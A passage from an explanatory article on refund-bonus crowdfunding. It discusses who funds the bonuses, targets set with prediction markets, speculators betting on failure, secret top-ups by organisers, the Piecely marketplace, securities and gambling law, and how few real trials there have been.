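Panickssery had suggested another use in research, paying for summaries of long papers. Suppose a report takes two hours to read, and a reader's time is worth $30 an hour. A summary that takes ten minutes to read and is half as useful is worth about $25 to that reader. A technical writer who wants $60 an hour for six hours' work needs $360. If 20 readers pay $20 each, that raises $400, and each reader gains $5. If only 19 sign up, the writer pays each of them a $5 bonus, or $95 in total.

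Another LessWrong user, Raemon, thought the main difficulty would be explaining to the researcher exactly what the funders wanted. Panickssery suggested letting well-known writers propose the work and define its goals themselves. That would also help find readers, though a writer with a large following may not need a bonus to raise $400.

### Who puts up the bonus money

In these campaigns, the organisers generally put up the bonus themselves. In theory they never have to pay it, but in practice they pay it about 33 percent of the time, according to notes on a talk by Tabarrok in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*. Early-bonus campaigns in the laboratory failed at the same rate. Three of the five real-money campaigns in the table missed their targets.

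Mowzer suggested that an advertiser or investor could put up the bonus in return for a share of the money if the campaign succeeded. Suppose a campaign for $1,000 offers a 20 percent refund bonus, and failed campaigns raise $700 on average. Each failure then costs the investor $140. If two-thirds of campaigns succeed, the investor breaks even by taking $70 from each success. If only two-fifths succeed, the investor has to take $210, which is a lot to take out of a research budget.

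Having an outside investor fund the bonuses also weakens the signal of quality that Cason and colleagues tested, because an organiser who offers a bonus with somebody else's money risks nothing. If a site paid the bonuses itself, it would attract people who invent projects designed to fail, pledge to them and collect the bonuses.

Payment fees add to the cost. In a failed campaign, the organiser and the backers both send money to the site, which then sends money back to the backers. Mowzer put the cost at about 10 percent, compared with 5 to 8 percent on ordinary crowdfunding sites, which charge only successful campaigns.

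### Setting a target without knowing demand

Mowzer blamed the earlier failures partly on targets that were too high, and proposed using prediction markets to choose better ones. An organiser would open a market where people bet on whether the campaign would raise a certain sum, treat the price as a rough probability, and launch only if the odds were good. Mowzer tried this on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The price implied about a 30 percent chance of raising $829, so he lowered the target to $629, which increased the estimate to 45 percent. He then raised more than two and a half times his original target.

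Manifold users had also bet on three of the earlier campaigns, giving the book review a 90 percent chance of success, the dinners 45 percent and dark mode 10 percent. All three missed their targets, which would happen only about 5 percent of the time if the probabilities were right and the outcomes independent. Mowzer nevertheless thought the forecasts were consistent with how much each campaign raised. Four play-money markets are too few to judge the method, but they erred in both directions. Bettors could hardly have known whether a popular blog would mention a campaign, and in two cases that mattered more than the price.

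A public forecast can also change the result. If a market gives a campaign a 10 percent chance of succeeding, people who only want the bonus have a reason to pledge, and their pledges raise that chance.

Some readers doubted that better pricing would be enough. One described a project that needs $1,000 but is worth only $500 to everyone combined. Either the campaign fails and the organiser pays the bonuses, or it succeeds and some backers overpay. Mowzer replied that an organiser who misjudges what people want, and takes up their attention, should bear the cost. Another reader suspected that most projects are either so popular that they don't need a bonus or so unpopular that one won't help. The laboratory results suggest that there are enough projects in between for a bonus to matter, but every project in those experiments was worth funding.

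### Betting on failure and topping up

Both Panickssery and Tabarrok openly invited sceptics to pledge for the bonus. With a bonus of 25 percent, someone who cares nothing for the project gains $5 on a $20 pledge if the campaign fails and loses $20 if it succeeds. Pledging is profitable on average if the chance of success is below 20 percent. If enough people pledge for this reason, they raise the chance of success to about 20 percent, as in the large groups that An and colleagues analysed. A project nobody wants could then go ahead about one time in five, funded by people who pledged only for the bonus.

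Mowzer thought speculators would be useful if everyone could see a running total. They would pledge to campaigns that were lagging, supporters would join once success looked likely, and free riders would give in and pledge near the deadline. He believed a progress bar would have saved the book review, which fell one $20 pledge short. One reader expected professional traders to push doubtful campaigns halfway and stop there, which would cost the organisers money and make it hard for anyone else to see which projects people wanted. Mowzer replied that people would eventually learn not to bet on failure.

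An organiser can also avoid paying the bonus by secretly pledging to their own campaign. Panickssery could have asked a friend to send the tenth $20 and then repaid the friend. He would have kept $180 and had to write the review. Instead, he took a $45 loss and reported it.

A secret top-up would not have harmed backers who wanted the review, as long as the organiser wrote it. Top-ups become a problem if an organiser knows the money is too little to finish the work but takes it anyway, because missing the target would mean paying refund bonuses, while failing to deliver would damage only the organiser's reputation. One reader suggested holding the bonus money until the organiser delivers, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as delivery. For research, that means judging whether a null result came from honest work.

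The developer of Piecely, a marketplace for digital content that opened in 2026, tried another solution. Creators on the site publish encrypted work and can offer a bonus from their own money if they miss a funding goal. According to *Piecely* (johndebord, 2026), backers may withdraw at any time before the deadline, and only the final total counts. If backers suspect that a creator is topping up the total and leave, the creator must either cover the whole goal and release the work, or miss the goal and pay the bonus to whoever remains.

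But free withdrawal lets a speculator pledge to every campaign on the first day and leave any that looks likely to succeed, so betting on failure costs almost nothing. The running total is also less informative, because backers can withdraw in the last minute. Players couldn't withdraw pledges in Cason and colleagues' 2021 experiment, so its success rates may not apply to Piecely.

### Is a refund bonus legal?

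Several of Mowzer's readers asked whether a refund bonus counts as a security, a type of financial product, such as a share, that American law regulates closely. Under the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, a deal is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Mowzer argued that a refund bonus is not a security under this test because backers make no profit from the work others do if the campaign succeeds, and the profit they make if it fails doesn't come from anyone's work.

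A reader answered that someone who pledges because they expect failure does expect a profit, which comes from the organiser's effort in setting up the contract. Another thought Mowzer might win in court but that a legal fight with the regulator would be ruinous anyway. None of these people spoke as a lawyer or cited a ruling on a refund bonus. One supporter of refund bonuses had come to think legal risk was the main reason no large crowdfunding site offered them.

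The bonus also looks like a bet. American laws generally define gambling as involving a stake, a prize and an outcome that depends on chance, and a backer who hopes for failure arguably has all three. People have suggested avoiding the problem by paying the bonus in shop vouchers or describing it as compensation for the backer's time, though a new name probably wouldn't change how a court sees it. Payment companies also have rules, and a reader who had considered building a similar site said that Stripe allows crowdfunding only with its written approval.

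### Finding an audience

Mowzer agreed with a reader that the biggest obstacle was that people don't understand the offer and suspect a scam. The reader advised him to recruit somebody well known to run a campaign, but Mowzer doubted that anyone would risk their reputation before there were several successes. Piecely's developer reports that AI agents immediately understand why pledging is the better choice, while people generally need to start with simpler kinds of funding.

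Similar sites without a bonus have also struggled. Jordan Braunstein runs Spartacus, a site where people promise to do something, such as join a union, if enough others promise too. In a pitch on Manifund, he wrote that EnsureDone and similar sites had "yet to gain much traction", though EnsureDone had only just opened. In 2026 he reported that Spartacus had the same trouble. Its small trials rarely reached their thresholds, and organisations didn't want to be the first to rely on an unknown site. He has since turned to AI safety groups. Nine organisations, some of them outside that field, have said they would try the site if it gets funding.

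An established site would already have the audience. Cason and colleagues thanked one of Kickstarter's founders and one of its vice presidents for comments on their 2021 paper, so people there knew about the idea. Mowzer recalled Tabarrok saying that he had approached crowdfunding sites, and Mowzer assumed they weren't interested. In an August 2026 Marginal Revolution post announcing a guide to the research, the evidence Tabarrok cited was still from laboratory experiments.

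A proper test would need far more campaigns than anyone has run. A site would have to randomly assign about 70 campaigns to offer a bonus and another 70 to offer only a refund to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the early bonus had in the laboratory. If the effect on real donors were half as large, the site would need roughly four times as many campaigns.
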